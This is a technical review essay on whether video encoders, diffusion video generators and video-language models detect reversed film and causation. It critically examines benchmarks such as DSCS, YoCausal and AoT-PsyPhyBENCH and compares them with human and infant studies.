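Both parts of the score also depend on things other than direction. In the reversal test on Something-Something v2, the probes named the original action correctly for 62% to 64% of clips with the V-JEPA models, 44% with VideoMAEv2 and 21% with VideoPrism. A probe that usually gets the original action wrong has little chance of switching to the right opposite, so r partly measures general skill at naming actions. To compute c, the researchers compared features patch by patch. Reversing a clip puts its last frame first, so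 unless the experimenter reorders the patches to match, c will fall for any clip with movement, even if the encoder processes every frame separately.

The last column of the table shows results on a simpler test, where the models differ much less. VideoPrism's DSCS is less than a sixth of V-JEPA 2.1's, but it is only about two points behind at telling opposite actions apart, and it beats VideoMAEv2. This test isn't perfect either, since an open fridge at the end of a clip reveals the answer.

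Encoders that learn from pixels also retain information about order. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames in their physics test, the accuracy of their strongest probe fell by 34 points with VideoMAEv2, 30 with V-JEPA 2 and 14 with V-JEPA 2.1. The probe must have relied on frame order to lose so much accuracy with VideoMAEv2.

### Direction probes on irreversible events

Events that can't happen in reverse provide a better test of irreversibility. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on frozen encoders to classify clips as forward or backward. The training clips came from Something-Something v2, with half of them reversed, and the test clips were a separate set showing physically or causally irreversible events. People classified 89.2% of the test set correctly, compared with 88.8% for the probe on the largest V-JEPA encoder and 85.0% for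 the probe on a smaller one.

V-JEPA's features therefore contain most of the information a person uses to judge these clips, though extracting it required a probe trained on direction labels. InternVideo2, another video encoder, also did well, reaching 81.1% after training on visual data alone. Han and colleagues did not test VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, so their results don't show whether predicting features works better.

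A further stage of contrastive training, to match clips with text, lowered InternVideo2's accuracy at the encoder's last layer to 49.5%. Probes on the middle layers still did well, and accuracy dropped only after the 25th layer, so the encoder was still computing the clip's direction but losing it before the output. Something similar may have happened in VideoPrism, but the DSCS can't show whether it did because it covers only the output.

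DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images, scored exactly 50.0%, the only score it could get in this test. It processes each frame separately, so reversing a clip changes only the order of the features. The probe averaged these features using weights that depended on what each feature contained, not when it occurred, so both versions of a clip produced the same average and the same answer. DINOv2's features are enough to tell opposite actions apart well when a method keeps the frames in order. *Chirality in Action* introduced such a method, called LiFT, which did this better than contemporary video encoders.

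*DisMo* (2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the high scores for V-JEPA. It paired clips with their reversed copies and plotted their features with UMAP, which places similar items close together. V-JEPA's features for forward and reversed clips were mixed together, even for irreversible actions such as diving into a pool. Features from DisMo's own model, which is designed to represent motion separately from appearance, formed two groups for diving but not for push-ups, as they should, since push-ups look much the same in reverse.

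The two findings on V-JEPA are compatible because its features hold information about direction, but that information makes up only a small part of what distinguishes one clip from another. A map of this kind mostly reflects the largest differences between clips, such as whether they show a pool or a gym, while a trained probe can pick out the much smaller difference that depends on direction.

### Planning with the same encoders

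The DSCS paper also tested whether the encoders were useful in a world model. Each frozen encoder was paired with an identical small network that predicts how the features will change after an action. A planner then used these predictions to make a simulated robot arm open a drawer and close a door. It chose the sequences of actions whose predicted features were closest to those in an expert's demonstration.

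With clean images, V-JEPA 2.1 completed 59 of 60 episodes and V-JEPA 2 completed 58, compared with 21 for VideoMAEv2 and 19 for VideoPrism. The researchers then degraded the images with noise, simulated snow or missing patches. Across these conditions, V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 episodes, V-JEPA 2 completed 40, VideoPrism 12 and VideoMAEv2 one. On a new task, opening a window, the two V-JEPA models succeeded in 35 and 34 of 40 episodes, VideoPrism in five and VideoMAEv2 in none.

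This is strong evidence that V-JEPA's features are better for planning, at least in this simulator. It is much weaker evidence that sensitivity to direction is the reason, because within each group the encoder with the higher DSCS was the worse planner. V-JEPA 2 scored higher than V-JEPA 2.1 on DSCS but completed half as many episodes with degraded images. VideoMAEv2 scored higher than VideoPrism and also did worse.

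The researchers point to a closer match in the predictions. After one step, the predicted features moved the object in the right direction in 82% to 87% of cases for the V-JEPA models and 70% to 77% for the others, which matches the DSCS ranking. But after five steps all four were between 93% and 97%, and VideoPrism tied for first place. A simpler explanation is that the V-JEPA features encode objects' positions more precisely. Using those features, a linear probe could locate the object to within about 10 or 11 millimetres, compared with 18 to 21 for the other two encoders. A robot arm needs that precision to grasp a drawer handle, whether or not its world model represents the arrow of time.

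### Do V-JEPA's masks hide the future?

The same researchers attribute the V-JEPA models' high scores to how the models were trained. They say V-JEPA hides a block of future patches and predicts it from earlier ones, so the encoder has to represent what comes next.

Bardes and colleagues instead hide the same several rectangular blocks of the picture in every frame. The encoder receives the area around the blocks throughout the clip, including the end. When a ball rolls behind the hidden area and comes out on the other side, the network can use both its entry and its exit to fill the gap.

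The V-JEPA team tried hiding later frames from the encoder. When the encoder received patches from only the first 12 of the 16 frames, accuracy on Something-Something v2 fell from 67.4% to 63.6%. With only the first six frames, it fell to 49.8%. The team kept the original masks, and Assran and colleagues used the same masking strategy for V-JEPA 2. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) also kept it in *V-JEPA 2.1* but added a loss on the visible patches.

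These masks cover the same parts of the picture in every frame, so reversing a clip leaves them unchanged and the training task favors neither direction. The task still encourages the encoder to represent order, because predicting where the ball will be in a given frame requires information about whether it is moving left or right. This is enough to explain how an encoder can distinguish a push from a pull.

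An encoder's knowledge of irreversibility has to come from its training videos. Nearly all of them run forward, so it can learn that rolling balls slow down and smoke spreads out. Training a V-JEPA model with half of the videos reversed could test this. The model would still need to distinguish leftward from rightward motion, so its DSCS should stay about the same. But smoke would now gather as often as it spread, so training would give the encoder no basis for treating either as more normal.

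One version of V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2-AC, does predict the future. Assran and colleagues trained it on 62 hours of robot video to predict the next frame's features from earlier frames and the robot's actions. But they froze the encoder first, so this training could not have changed the encoder's features.

Predicting features and predicting forward in time are separate choices. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2026), for example, describes an encoder that processes frames in order and masks past and future differently, but reconstructs pixels. To find out which choice matters, researchers would need encoders with all four combinations, trained on the same data. A simpler first step would be to run the reversal test on matched encoders like those of Bardes and colleagues, which differed only in whether they predicted features or pixels.

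### Training backward and scoring backward

A model can respond very differently to reversed input even if its training task has no preferred direction. This is easier to see in language models, because they assign a probability to every sequence.

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, 2024) trained pairs of models on the same text. In each pair, one model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from those before it, while the other learned to predict the previous token from those after it. In theory the two should do equally well, because the probability of a whole text is the same whichever end the calculation starts from.

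The paper illustrates this with the 81 multiplications of two digits from 1 to 9, written in the form 3 × 4 = 12. Reading forward, each of the first two digits is one of nine possibilities and has a surprisal of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. Those digits determine the answer, so it adds nothing and the total is 4.4 nats. Reading backward, the final 2 has a surprisal of 1.91 nats, the 1 adds 1.10, the 4 adds 1.39, and the 3 adds nothing because 12 divided by 4 is 3. The total is again 4.4 nats.

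Real models nearly reached this equality. At 405 million parameters, the backward model's loss in English was 0.76% higher than the forward model's (2.902 compared with 2.880 nats per token), and in French it was 2.65% higher. The forward model also had the lower loss in the other six languages of the main experiments. The gap grew with context length, and it was small or inconsistent in the smallest models. Reversing the way the text was split into tokens made no difference.

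Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some calculations are easier in one direction. They trained two models, one forward and one backward, on strings containing two prime numbers followed by their product. A perfect model would have a loss of 17.6 nats per string in either direction. The forward model, which has to multiply, reached 22.2, while the backward model, which has to recognise such products and factor them, reached 30.2. The gap measures how much harder one direction is to learn, not whether the events in a text could happen in reverse.

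An experiment with reversed input uses only one trained model. The three-state ring from the first section shows how much this matters. The ring steps clockwise with probability 3/4, so a perfect forward model has an average loss of

−3/4 × ln(3/4) − 1/4 × ln(1/4) ≈ 0.56 nats per step

A second model, trained to predict the previous state, has exactly the same loss, because each state's predecessor is also easy to guess three times out of four. The gap of the kind that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured is therefore zero. But if the first model receives a reversed record, three quarters of the steps are of the kind to which it gave a probability of only 1/4. Its loss rises to

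−3/4 × ln(1/4) − 1/4 × ln(3/4) ≈ 1.11 nats per step

The difference of 0.55 nats is the ring's entropy production per step.

Training in reverse order shows whether a sequence is harder to learn from its end, while scoring reversed input with a forward model shows how improbable the reversed sequence is. For a perfect model, the average difference between the scores for forward and reversed input equals the average log-likelihood ratio ℓ.

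Papadopoulos and colleagues leave open whether video also has a direction that is easier to learn. With V-JEPA's masks, neither direction should be easier, since training on reversed video is the same problem with the frames numbered in reverse. A difference could appear only in a model that predicts later frames from earlier ones, such as V-JEPA 2-AC.

### Prediction error on reversed physics

The second experiment of 2026 applies the reversed-input test to film. *Temporal Reversal Asymmetry*, a short workshop paper, compares four video models' prediction loss on 380 physics simulations played forward and in reverse. Written as a difference, the measure is

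TRA = loss on the reversed film − loss on the forward film

A positive value means the model predicts the forward film better. The test uses no labels from which a model could learn the answer, unlike the direction probes of Han and colleagues.

For V-JEPA 2, the asymmetry varied continuously with how quickly the simulated objects lost energy. It was close to zero for reversible motion, highest at intermediate rates of energy loss, and close to zero again when the objects stopped very quickly. For bouncing, it peaked at a restitution of 0.5, where a ball leaves the floor at half its impact speed. Two other models, MVD and Hiera, showed almost no asymmetry in any of the simulations. VideoMAE V2 had a negative asymmetry, so it predicted the reversed films better.

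This experiment comes closer to testing irreversibility than the DSCS, because it includes reversible motion as a control and varies the energy loss in small steps. But the peak shows that V-JEPA 2's loss does not measure entropy production. A ball dropped from one metre with a restitution of 0.5 rises to 25 centimetres after the first bounce and about 6 after the second. With a restitution of 0.1, it loses 99% of its energy in the first bounce and rises only one centimetre. The second ball dissipates its energy sooner, and its reversed film is no more plausible, since a ball lying on the floor suddenly leaps to one metre. But nothing moves for most of that film, and the loss is averaged over the clip. *Temporal Reversal Asymmetry* interprets the peak as a sign that V-JEPA 2 recognises irreversible processes by how they look, which fits a response to visible slowing.

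The asymmetry may have a simpler cause, depending on how the experimenter calculates the loss. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) points out that V-JEPA's training loss measures error about the future if the model receives the first frames of a clip and has to predict the rest. A film of a bouncing ball losing energy ends with very little movement, which is easy to predict, whereas the reversed film ends with the largest bounces. A program that merely repeated the last visible frame would therefore do better on the forward film, producing a positive asymmetry without having learned any physics. It would show no such advantage on a ball that bounced forever.

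The other models' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because the easier endings should have helped them too if they faced the same forecasting task. But VideoMAE V2's score was negative, even though a model that had learned nothing about direction should score zero and one that had learned from forward film should score higher. Something other than knowledge of time's direction must have made the reversed films easier for VideoMAE V2, and it could have affected V-JEPA 2's score too.

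As one control, the experimenter could score the program that repeats the last frame on the same 380 simulations and subtract its asymmetry between forward and reversed clips from each model's. As a second, they could hide the same part of the picture throughout each clip, as in V-JEPA's training, so that the model has to predict the same movement in both directions. If V-JEPA 2 still did better on the forward clips, their quieter endings could not explain the difference.

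## Video generators tested for causation with reversed film

A model that responds to reversed film may be responding to causation or to other cues, such as slowing, spreading or the habits of camera operators. Psychologists had a similar problem with infants, who can't explain what they noticed. *Do Six-Month-Old Infants Perceive Causality?* (Leslie and Keeble, 1987) addressed it by comparing infants' responses to two reversed films, only one of which showed a cause. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to video generators.

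### Infants and reversed collisions

One group of infants watched a film of a red brick sliding into a second brick, which moved off at once. Adults see the first brick launch the second. Another group watched a nearly identical film with a pause between the contact and the second brick's movement, which removes the impression of a push. Each film repeated until the infants lost interest, and then the researchers played it backwards.

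Reversing either film makes the bricks move in the opposite direction and order. Reversing the launching film also swaps the roles, so the brick that pushed is now pushed. If infants had noticed only the motion, both groups should have regained interest equally. Those who had seen the launching film regained more, which suggests that they had registered which brick pushed the other.

The comparison works because the two films differ only in the pause. It tests causal roles but not the arrow of time, because a reversed launch is still an ordinary event, one brick pushing another. Even the best possible classifier would be right only half the time about whether the film was running forward or backward. YoCausal instead relies on reversed events looking wrong. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it fails on events that look the same in reverse, such as the swinging balls of a Newton's cradle.

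### Denoising loss as surprise

The generators in YoCausal are diffusion models, which learn to produce video by removing noise. During training, an experimenter mixes a real clip with random noise:

noisy clip = √a × clip + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a runs from almost 1, where the clip is nearly clean, to almost 0, where it is nearly all noise. The network receives the noisy clip and estimates the noise in it. The denoising loss is the average squared difference between the estimated and true noise. To separate the noise from the picture, the network has to use patterns learned in training, so the loss tends to be lower for the kinds of clip that were common there.

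This loss can be treated as surprise because, averaged over all noise levels with suitable weights, it gives an upper bound on −ln p(clip), where p is the probability the model assigns to the clip. The loss on a reversed clip minus the loss on the original is therefore a rough estimate of the log-likelihood ratio ℓ.

Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, used this loss to compare simulated clips of possible and impossible events. They treat a lower loss as equivalent to a higher probability, but the loss is only a bound on −ln p, so this isn't guaranteed. If −ln p is 9 for one clip and 8 for another, and the bounds are 10 and 12, the first clip has the lower bound but is less probable.

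The generators in YoCausal process all the frames in a stretch of video together, so they avoid the forecasting problem from the previous section, where a quiet ending could make the forward film easier to predict. The forward and reversed versions of a clip contain the same frames, and the network receives all of them with noise added.

### From losses to two indices

For each clip, Xie's team make a reversed copy and choose ten evenly spread noise levels, leaving out the completely clean and completely noisy ends. At each level, they add the same random noise sample to both versions. The model estimates the noise in each version, with the clip's original caption as its text prompt. The team average the ten losses for each version, and the forward clip wins if its average is lower.

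The Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) is the percentage of clips for which the model's loss is lower on the forward version than on the reversed one. Chance is 50%. The index uses only the sign of the difference in loss, so a small difference counts as much as a large one.

The researchers calculate the RSI separately for four collections and then average the results:

- 500 everyday clips from Moments in Time, which covers people, animals and natural events
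- 132 clips of physical events from Physics-IQ
- 400 clips of human actions from Kinetics
- 200 clips of animals from Animal Kingdom

The physics clips last five seconds and the others last three. The four results for CogVideoX-5B, a generator with five billion parameters, are 31.1%, 67.4%, 63.2% and 38.0%. They average 49.9%, almost exactly chance.

The Causality Cognition Index, or CCI, takes over the comparison from the infant experiment. A video-language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, sorts the clips into those that visibly show one event causing another and those that don't. The index is

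CCI = RSI on causal clips − RSI on non-causal clips

CogVideoX-5B has an RSI of 51.4% on causal clips and 46.3% on non-causal ones, and the difference of 5.1 points is its CCI. The subtraction is meant to isolate the model's response to causation, because reversal disrupts the ordinary flow of time in both groups but swaps cause and effect only in the causal clips.

### Thirteen generators and a human baseline

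Xie and colleagues tested 13 open models released between 2023 and 2025. They also asked people to watch both versions of each clip, one after the other, and pick out the reversed one. The annotators answered "unknown" for about 20% of clips, and each "unknown" was scored as half correct. When they did choose, they were right roughly 85% of the time.

| Model | Everyday | Physics | Human actions | Animals | RSI | CCI |
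|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.6% | 57.6% | 54.3% | 65.0% | 58.9% | −0.2 |
| LTX-Video-13B | 61.2% | 47.7% | 47.5% | 69.5% | 56.5% | −4.3 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 36.8% | 77.3% | 66.2% | 36.5% | 54.2% | over 5.1 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | 37.6% | 70.5% | 66.9% | 38.0% | 53.2% | over 5.1 |
| HunyuanVideo | 25.8% | 64.4% | 86.5% | 31.5% | 52.1% | −0.3 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | 34.4% | 72.0% | 63.8% | 37.5% | 51.9% | −2.1 |
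| CogVideoX-5B | 31.1% | 67.4% | 63.2% | 38.0% | 49.9% | 5.1 |
| Mochi 1 | 37.8% | 43.2% | 76.5% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 3.9 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 28.8% | 62.1% | 62.9% | 33.5% | 46.8% | 4.9 |
| AnimateDiff SD 1.5 | 33.0% | 32.6% | 61.7% | 55.5% | 45.7% | −5.2 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 29.8% | 59.1% | 59.2% | 34.0% | 45.5% | over 5.1 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 33.2% | 40.2% | 56.6% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 0.9 |
| AnimateDiff SDXL | 27.8% | 41.7% | 48.7% | 46.5% | 41.2% | −5.1 |
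| People | 76.6% | 91.7% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 79.1% | 8.7 |

The two indices rank the models differently. LTX-Video-2B has the highest RSI but a CCI of about zero, while CogVideoX-5B is at chance on the RSI and has one of the higher CCIs. The researchers conclude that perceiving the arrow of time does not imply understanding causality, and that even the best models are far behind people.

People score well above every model on the everyday and physics clips. On human actions, HunyuanVideo and Mochi 1 match or beat people, and on animals LTX-Video-13B comes within three points of them. The conclusion about causality depends on whether the two indices measure what their names suggest, and the table's four middle columns give reasons to doubt that they do.

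### Results far below chance

HunyuanVideo gave the forward version the lower loss in only 129 of the 500 everyday clips. A model with no information about direction would do so in about 250, give or take 11. Ten other models also scored below 40% on these clips, and only the two LTX models scored 40% or higher.

HunyuanVideo's 26% accuracy is too far below 50% to come from guessing. Flipping every answer would make it right 74% of the time, close to people's 77%. Its loss therefore responds to some consistent difference between the two versions, but is usually lower for the reversed one, the opposite of what would be expected from a model trained on forward film.

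HunyuanVideo scored 86.5% on the human-action clips. It responds strongly to something that points one way in two collections and the opposite way in the other two, so its average of 52.1% wrongly suggests that it is barely sensitive to direction.

Yuan and colleagues had found similar results with their simulated clips. For waving cloth, eight of their 12 models had lower loss on the impossible version in more than three-quarters of the pairs. The researchers suggest a simplicity bias, meaning that some impossible events are visually easier to model than real ones. Reversing a film doesn't change its individual frames, so any difference in simplicity would have to come from their order or from how the generator encodes them.

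One obvious possible cause is the encoding, which isn't symmetric in time. Most generators first compress the video into latents, which are compact blocks of numbers, and add noise to those rather than to the frames. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Wan 2.1's encoding in *Conditional Residual Prediction*. The first frame gets its own latent, each later group of four frames shares one, and each latent also depends on earlier frames. Reversing a clip therefore produces different latents rather than the same ones in reverse order, and the original last frame is now the one that gets its own latent.

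Frame quality after this compression also varies with the frame's position. *Improved Video VAE for Latent Video Diffusion Model* (2024) attributes unbalanced performance between frames to encoders of this kind. In *VAE Rhythm* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues passed real clips through Wan 2.1's encoder and decoder and found that this leaves a periodic pattern of errors. They excluded the first frame of each stretch from their measurements because the encoder treats it separately.

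A three-second clip at Wan's frame rate makes about 13 latents, so the first one contributes roughly 8% of the total loss, which could be enough to decide many close comparisons. But an asymmetric encoder can push the RSI away from 50% only if the footage also differs consistently between beginning and end, for example because clips start with a sharper frame than they finish with. If beginnings and endings looked alike on average, the encoder's effect would favour the forward version as often as the reversed one. A consistent difference is plausible because video files often store the first frame as a complete picture and later ones as changes.

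This can't be the whole explanation, because the two AnimateDiff models don't compress time and still scored only 28% and 33% on the everyday clips. In these models, each frame gets its own latent whichever way the clip runs.

File handling could affect these models too. If an experimenter saves only the reversed copy as a new video file, that copy goes through one more round of compression and loses fine detail, which might make it easier to denoise. Wei and colleagues found that the video format made no difference, but their network received only optical flow, so their result doesn't rule this out.

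Two checks would help narrow down the cause. The first is to run the test on simulated billiards without energy loss, where forward and reversed films are equally likely. Even a time-asymmetric encoder should give an RSI of 50% over many such clips, so any other result would suggest a problem with how the files were handled. The second is to leave the first latent out of the loss, or cut a few frames from each end of the clip, and see whether the result for everyday clips changes. These checks wouldn't cover every possible cause, but they need only the models and clips the researchers already have.

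The leading RSI is hard to interpret until someone finds out what pushes the other models below 50%, because the same cause may be raising the LTX models' scores. The LTX models do well on everyday and animal clips, where almost all the others do badly, and do worse on human actions, where the others do well. They also compress video far more than the other generators, in both space and time.

The ranking on the physics clips is more believable. These clips show clear effects of gravity, fluids and collisions, and people identify their reversed versions most reliably. Wan 2.2 A14B was correct on 102 of the 132 clips, which is very unlikely to be luck, while the two LTX models were near chance. The same unknown cue could also have contributed to this result, but the result at least agrees with what people see in the films.

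### Does the second index isolate causation?

Subtracting one RSI from the other removes a bias only if the bias affects causal and non-causal clips equally. In the infant experiment, the two films differed only by a pause. In YoCausal, the causal clips might show someone chopping wood and the non-causal ones a bird gliding, so the two sets can differ in many ways besides causation.

Entropy is the most important of these. When one thing visibly causes another, something often breaks, spills or comes to rest. One example in Gemini's instructions is a pencil that leaves writing on paper, which is a lasting change as well as an effect. A model that represents no causes could still get a positive CCI by recognising irreversible changes. If such changes are visible in 60% of the causal clips and 50% of the non-causal ones, and the model always recognises them and guesses on the rest, its RSI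 is 80% on causal clips and 75% on non-causal ones. Its CCI is then 5 points, about the same as CogVideoX-5B's.

To control for differences in motion, Xie and colleagues measured the magnitude of the optical flow in both groups of clips. They found almost no difference, with an effect size of 0.057, where 0.2 counts as small. They take this as evidence that Gemini sorted the clips by causation and not by the amount of motion.

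The amount of motion in a clip is a reasonable check on Gemini's labels, but it is a poor measure of entropy. A film has essentially the same amount of motion in both directions, because reversal changes the direction of each movement but not its size. Two groups of clips can therefore have the same amount of motion and still differ in how clearly they show the direction of time. In the billiards simulations of Wei and colleagues, for example, balls moved in every clip, but the direction of time was visible only when the balls lost energy.

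A better control would pair each causal clip with a non-causal one whose direction is equally easy for people, or a direction classifier, to judge. If a generator still did better on the causal clips, ease of judging direction couldn't explain the difference.

A higher CCI is also not always a sign of a better model. A model that recognised the direction of every clip would have an RSI of 100% on both causal and non-causal clips, so its CCI would be zero, the same as that of a model that guessed every time. People have a CCI of 8.7 points because they do better on the causal clips, which may only mean that more of the non-causal clips look plausible in both directions.

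Negative scores are also hard to explain. Xie and colleagues attribute them to models that do not understand causality at all and so treat both kinds of reversed clip as equally anomalous. But such models would score zero, and the AnimateDiff models scored −5 points.

Much of the spread in scores may be due to chance. If Gemini put half of each collection in each group, random variation alone would give the CCI a standard error of about three points, because the 132 physics clips count for a quarter of the result. An uneven split would make the error larger. Even with the even split, the scores of CogVideoX-5B and both AnimateDiff models are within two standard errors of zero. Comparisons between models may be somewhat more reliable, since every model is tested on the same clips, but the difference between CogVideoX-5B and LTX-Video-2B is too small to support strong conclusions.

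Direction and causation are still different, as the frictionless billiard ball in the first section shows, but YoCausal's scores don't establish which generators represent only one of them.

### Captions and labels

Xie and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. One is that the caption describes the forward clip, so the loss on the reversed clip might rise only because that clip no longer matches the caption. To check this, they repeated the test on three models with an empty caption.

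| Model | RSI with caption | RSI without | CCI with caption | CCI without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 52.1% | 51.2% | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.9% | 47.6% | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9% | 56.9% | −0.2 | −0.3 |

(For LTX-Video-2B with a caption, the paper's own comparison gives a CCI of 0.93. Its full results list −0.20 for this model and 0.93 for CogVideoX-2B, so the first figure is probably a slip.)

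The RSI fell by one to two points in each case, so the caption seems to help the forward version slightly, but it can't be the main reason for LTX-Video-2B's lead. The test is less informative for the other two models, because their averages started near 50% and would have stayed there even if the results on the separate collections had changed greatly in opposite directions.

The other reply is that the labels contain errors. On 60 clips that people had chosen as clear cases, 30 causal and 30 not, Gemini labelled 50 correctly, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 82.8%. This suggests a higher error rate on ordinary footage, and putting clips in the wrong group tends to pull the CCI towards zero.

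The researchers also had GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B sort the clips, then compared the resulting rankings of the 13 generators. The correlations were between 0.67 and 0.69 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages zero when they are unrelated. About one pair of generators in six therefore swapped places when the labelling model changed. These correlations overstate how stable the CCI is, because the rankings combine each generator's place on the CCI with its place on the RSI, and the overall RSI doesn't depend on the labels.

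### Human ratings and newer generators

If the indices capture something about causation, models that score well should also generate films in which causes and effects look right. Xie's team had people compare the generators' output on prompts with clear causes. In the first version of this comparison, which used one model from each of six families, the correlation between people's ranking and the combined ranking was only 0.33. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least this well about a quarter of the time. People placed HunyuanVideo first, despite its slightly negative CCI, and CogVideoX-5B fifth.

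The October 2026 version of the paper extends the comparison to all 13 models and reports a correlation of 0.67 between the ranking and people's judgments, which chance would rarely produce. This is evidence that the ranking tracks something people care about. But the ranking correlates almost as strongly with the number of parameters, at 0.66. Larger models tend to make more convincing films for many reasons, so the agreement with people may reflect size more than any understanding of causation. Comparing models of similar size would help separate these explanations. Even then, a generator with a low loss on real forward film might still produce films in which changes undo themselves.

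The ranking correlates less strongly (0.51) with the results of Yuan and colleagues on possible and impossible physics, and hardly at all (0.10) with ratings of how attractive the generated films are. The 0.10 correlation rules out the simple explanation that generators score well just by making attractive films.

The October version still covers the same 13 generators, so its results don't show how 2026 models would do. The test needs a model's denoising loss, so only the companies that own closed models can run it on them.

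Newer models would probably have the same encoding problem. Sun and colleagues looked for the periodic trace of frame grouping in 39 versions of 31 generators and found it in most, including HunyuanVideo 1.5, LTX 2.3 and Wan 2.6. Optica, a generator built by Zheng and Liu's team, is an alternative that encodes every frame separately. This avoids the special first frame, but Optica predicts later parts of a film from earlier ones, so a test on it would again have to account for quiet endings that are easy to predict.

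A closer copy of the infant experiment would avoid much of this trouble. An experimenter could render one film in which a ball rolls into a second ball and sets it moving, with enough friction to show the direction of time, and another in which the second ball waits half a second before it moves. Reversal would change the motion in both films in nearly the same way. If reversal raised a generator's loss more for the film without the pause, over many shapes, speeds and backgrounds, differences in scenery or in the amount of entropy could hardly explain it. A ball that starts moving by itself is unusual in either direction, so the experimenter would have to compare the rises in loss rather than the losses themselves.

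## Video-language models asked which way a clip runs

YoCausal compares losses because a video generator can't answer questions, but an experimenter can show a clip to a video-language model and ask which way the clip is running. In such a model, an encoder turns the video into features, a connector converts them into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. A fault in any of these parts could cause a wrong answer, and researchers disagree about which part is responsible.

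### How people judge reversed clips

Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa (2023) provide the human scores for comparison in *Ready to detect a reversal of time's arrow*. They showed ten people 360 three-second clips of everyday scenes, each once forward and once reversed, on different days. People pressed a button as soon as they decided which way a clip ran. The researchers left out clips with zooming, panning or scene changes, which removed one of the shortcuts that Wei and colleagues found.

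People were wrong about 39% of the reversed clips but only 9% of the forward ones. When shown a clip of three cats eating from a dish, all ten people answered "forward" for both versions. The researchers estimate that, without evidence either way, people expect a clip to be running forward with 73% probability. These odds of 2.7 to one add about 1 to the log-likelihood ratio ℓ from the first section, so a person answers "backward" only if ℓ is below about −1. This bias makes sense in daily life, where hardly any film runs backward, but it lowers accuracy in an experiment where half the clips do.

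All ten people judged both versions correctly for 66 of the clips. On these clips, they recognised reversals faster than they confirmed normal play, with response times peaking at 1.19 seconds for reversals and 1.38 seconds for normal play. One clip shows a boy slamming a bucket into a muddy puddle. When it is reversed, the splashed water comes back together after about 0.6 seconds, and everyone pressed "reverse" between 0.7 and 1.1 seconds. A second group, who saw only 0.3-second pieces, also agreed unanimously on the piece with the splash.

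The researchers used d′, a measure of how well people tell two things apart regardless of which answer they favour, to find out which movements helped. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart, and it was 1.7 across all the clips. Forward travel by people, animals or vehicles raised d′ the most, by 1.88. Dividing something by hand or with a tool raised it by 1.74, adding one thing to another by 1.28, falling by 1.00, and spreading or exploding by 0.87. Back-and-forth movement lowered it by 1.04.

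Material spreading out, the most direct visible sign of entropy, was the weakest of the five helpful cues. The strongest was that people and animals usually travel face first. A reversed film of someone walking breaks no physical law, but it looks odd because people seldom walk backwards. A high score on these clips can therefore reflect knowledge of habits as well as physics.

### The same clips shown to models

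In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) turned these clips into a benchmark called AoT-PsyPhyBENCH. They removed the 148 clips with back-and-forth movement, which left 212 clips, or 424 videos counting the reversed copies. People had judged 89.2% of these correctly. The researchers then gave the videos to eleven models and asked for one letter, F or B.

The table lists some of the results. The last two columns follow from scores that the paper gives for each answer.

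| | All videos | Forward videos | Reversed videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.2% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% | 67% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.9% | 78% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% | 96% | 16% |
| o3 | 55.2% | 92% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 90% | 16% |
| Cosmos-Reason1 | 52.1% | 22% | 82% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

Most of the models were biased towards answering "forward", much more strongly than people are. Qwen2-VL-7B always answered "forward". Cosmos-Reason1 was biased towards the opposite answer, possibly because its training included about 30,000 pairs of forward and reversed clips.

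Overall accuracy depends on both this lean and the ability to tell the two directions apart. Calculating d′ from the table measures that ability separately. People score about 2.8, far above GPT-5 at about 0.8 and GPT-4.1 at about 0.5. GPT-5's lower accuracy is therefore due to its stronger lean, and it may tell the directions apart at least as well as GPT-4.1.

Matta's team tried several ways to raise the scores. Longer reasoning did not help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1%, the best result in the study, at its lowest reasoning setting and 58.7% at its highest. The researchers write that extra reasoning often makes performance worse, but this difference is ten videos and could be due to chance. Showing GPT-4.1 four solved examples lowered its score from 60.0% to 55.5%, while GPT-5 gained about a point.

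Frame rate is another possible cause of the gap, but it can't explain most of it. Most of the models received only two or four frames per second, which is too few to capture some cues to direction. In *Recognising the dynamic form of fire*, people could tell forward from reversed film of a hearth fire at normal speed, but they were guessing once the picture changed only ten times a second. However, GPT-4.1 scored 60.6% with all 30 frames per second and 60.1% with four, and splashes and falls last long enough to show up in a few frames.

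The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen models on up to 5,000 labelled clips. This weakened the models' bias towards answering "forward", but accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%.

One example suggests that a model can describe how an event normally unfolds and still have difficulty recognizing it in reverse. In a reversed clip of two men arm-wrestling, an arm rises from the table. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompted to reason step by step, correctly wrote that the men start with clasped hands and that each tries to force the other's arm down, but then wrote that the clip showed no sign of reversed motion.

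Matta and colleagues conclude more broadly that such models "lack the inductive biases required for temporal continuity and causal understanding". An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others before seeing the evidence. The same claim appears in the version published in May 2026.

### Newer models on related tests

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the newest models in that comparison, and both now have successors. The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on AoT-PsyPhyBENCH. Other tests cover some newer systems, mostly open ones.

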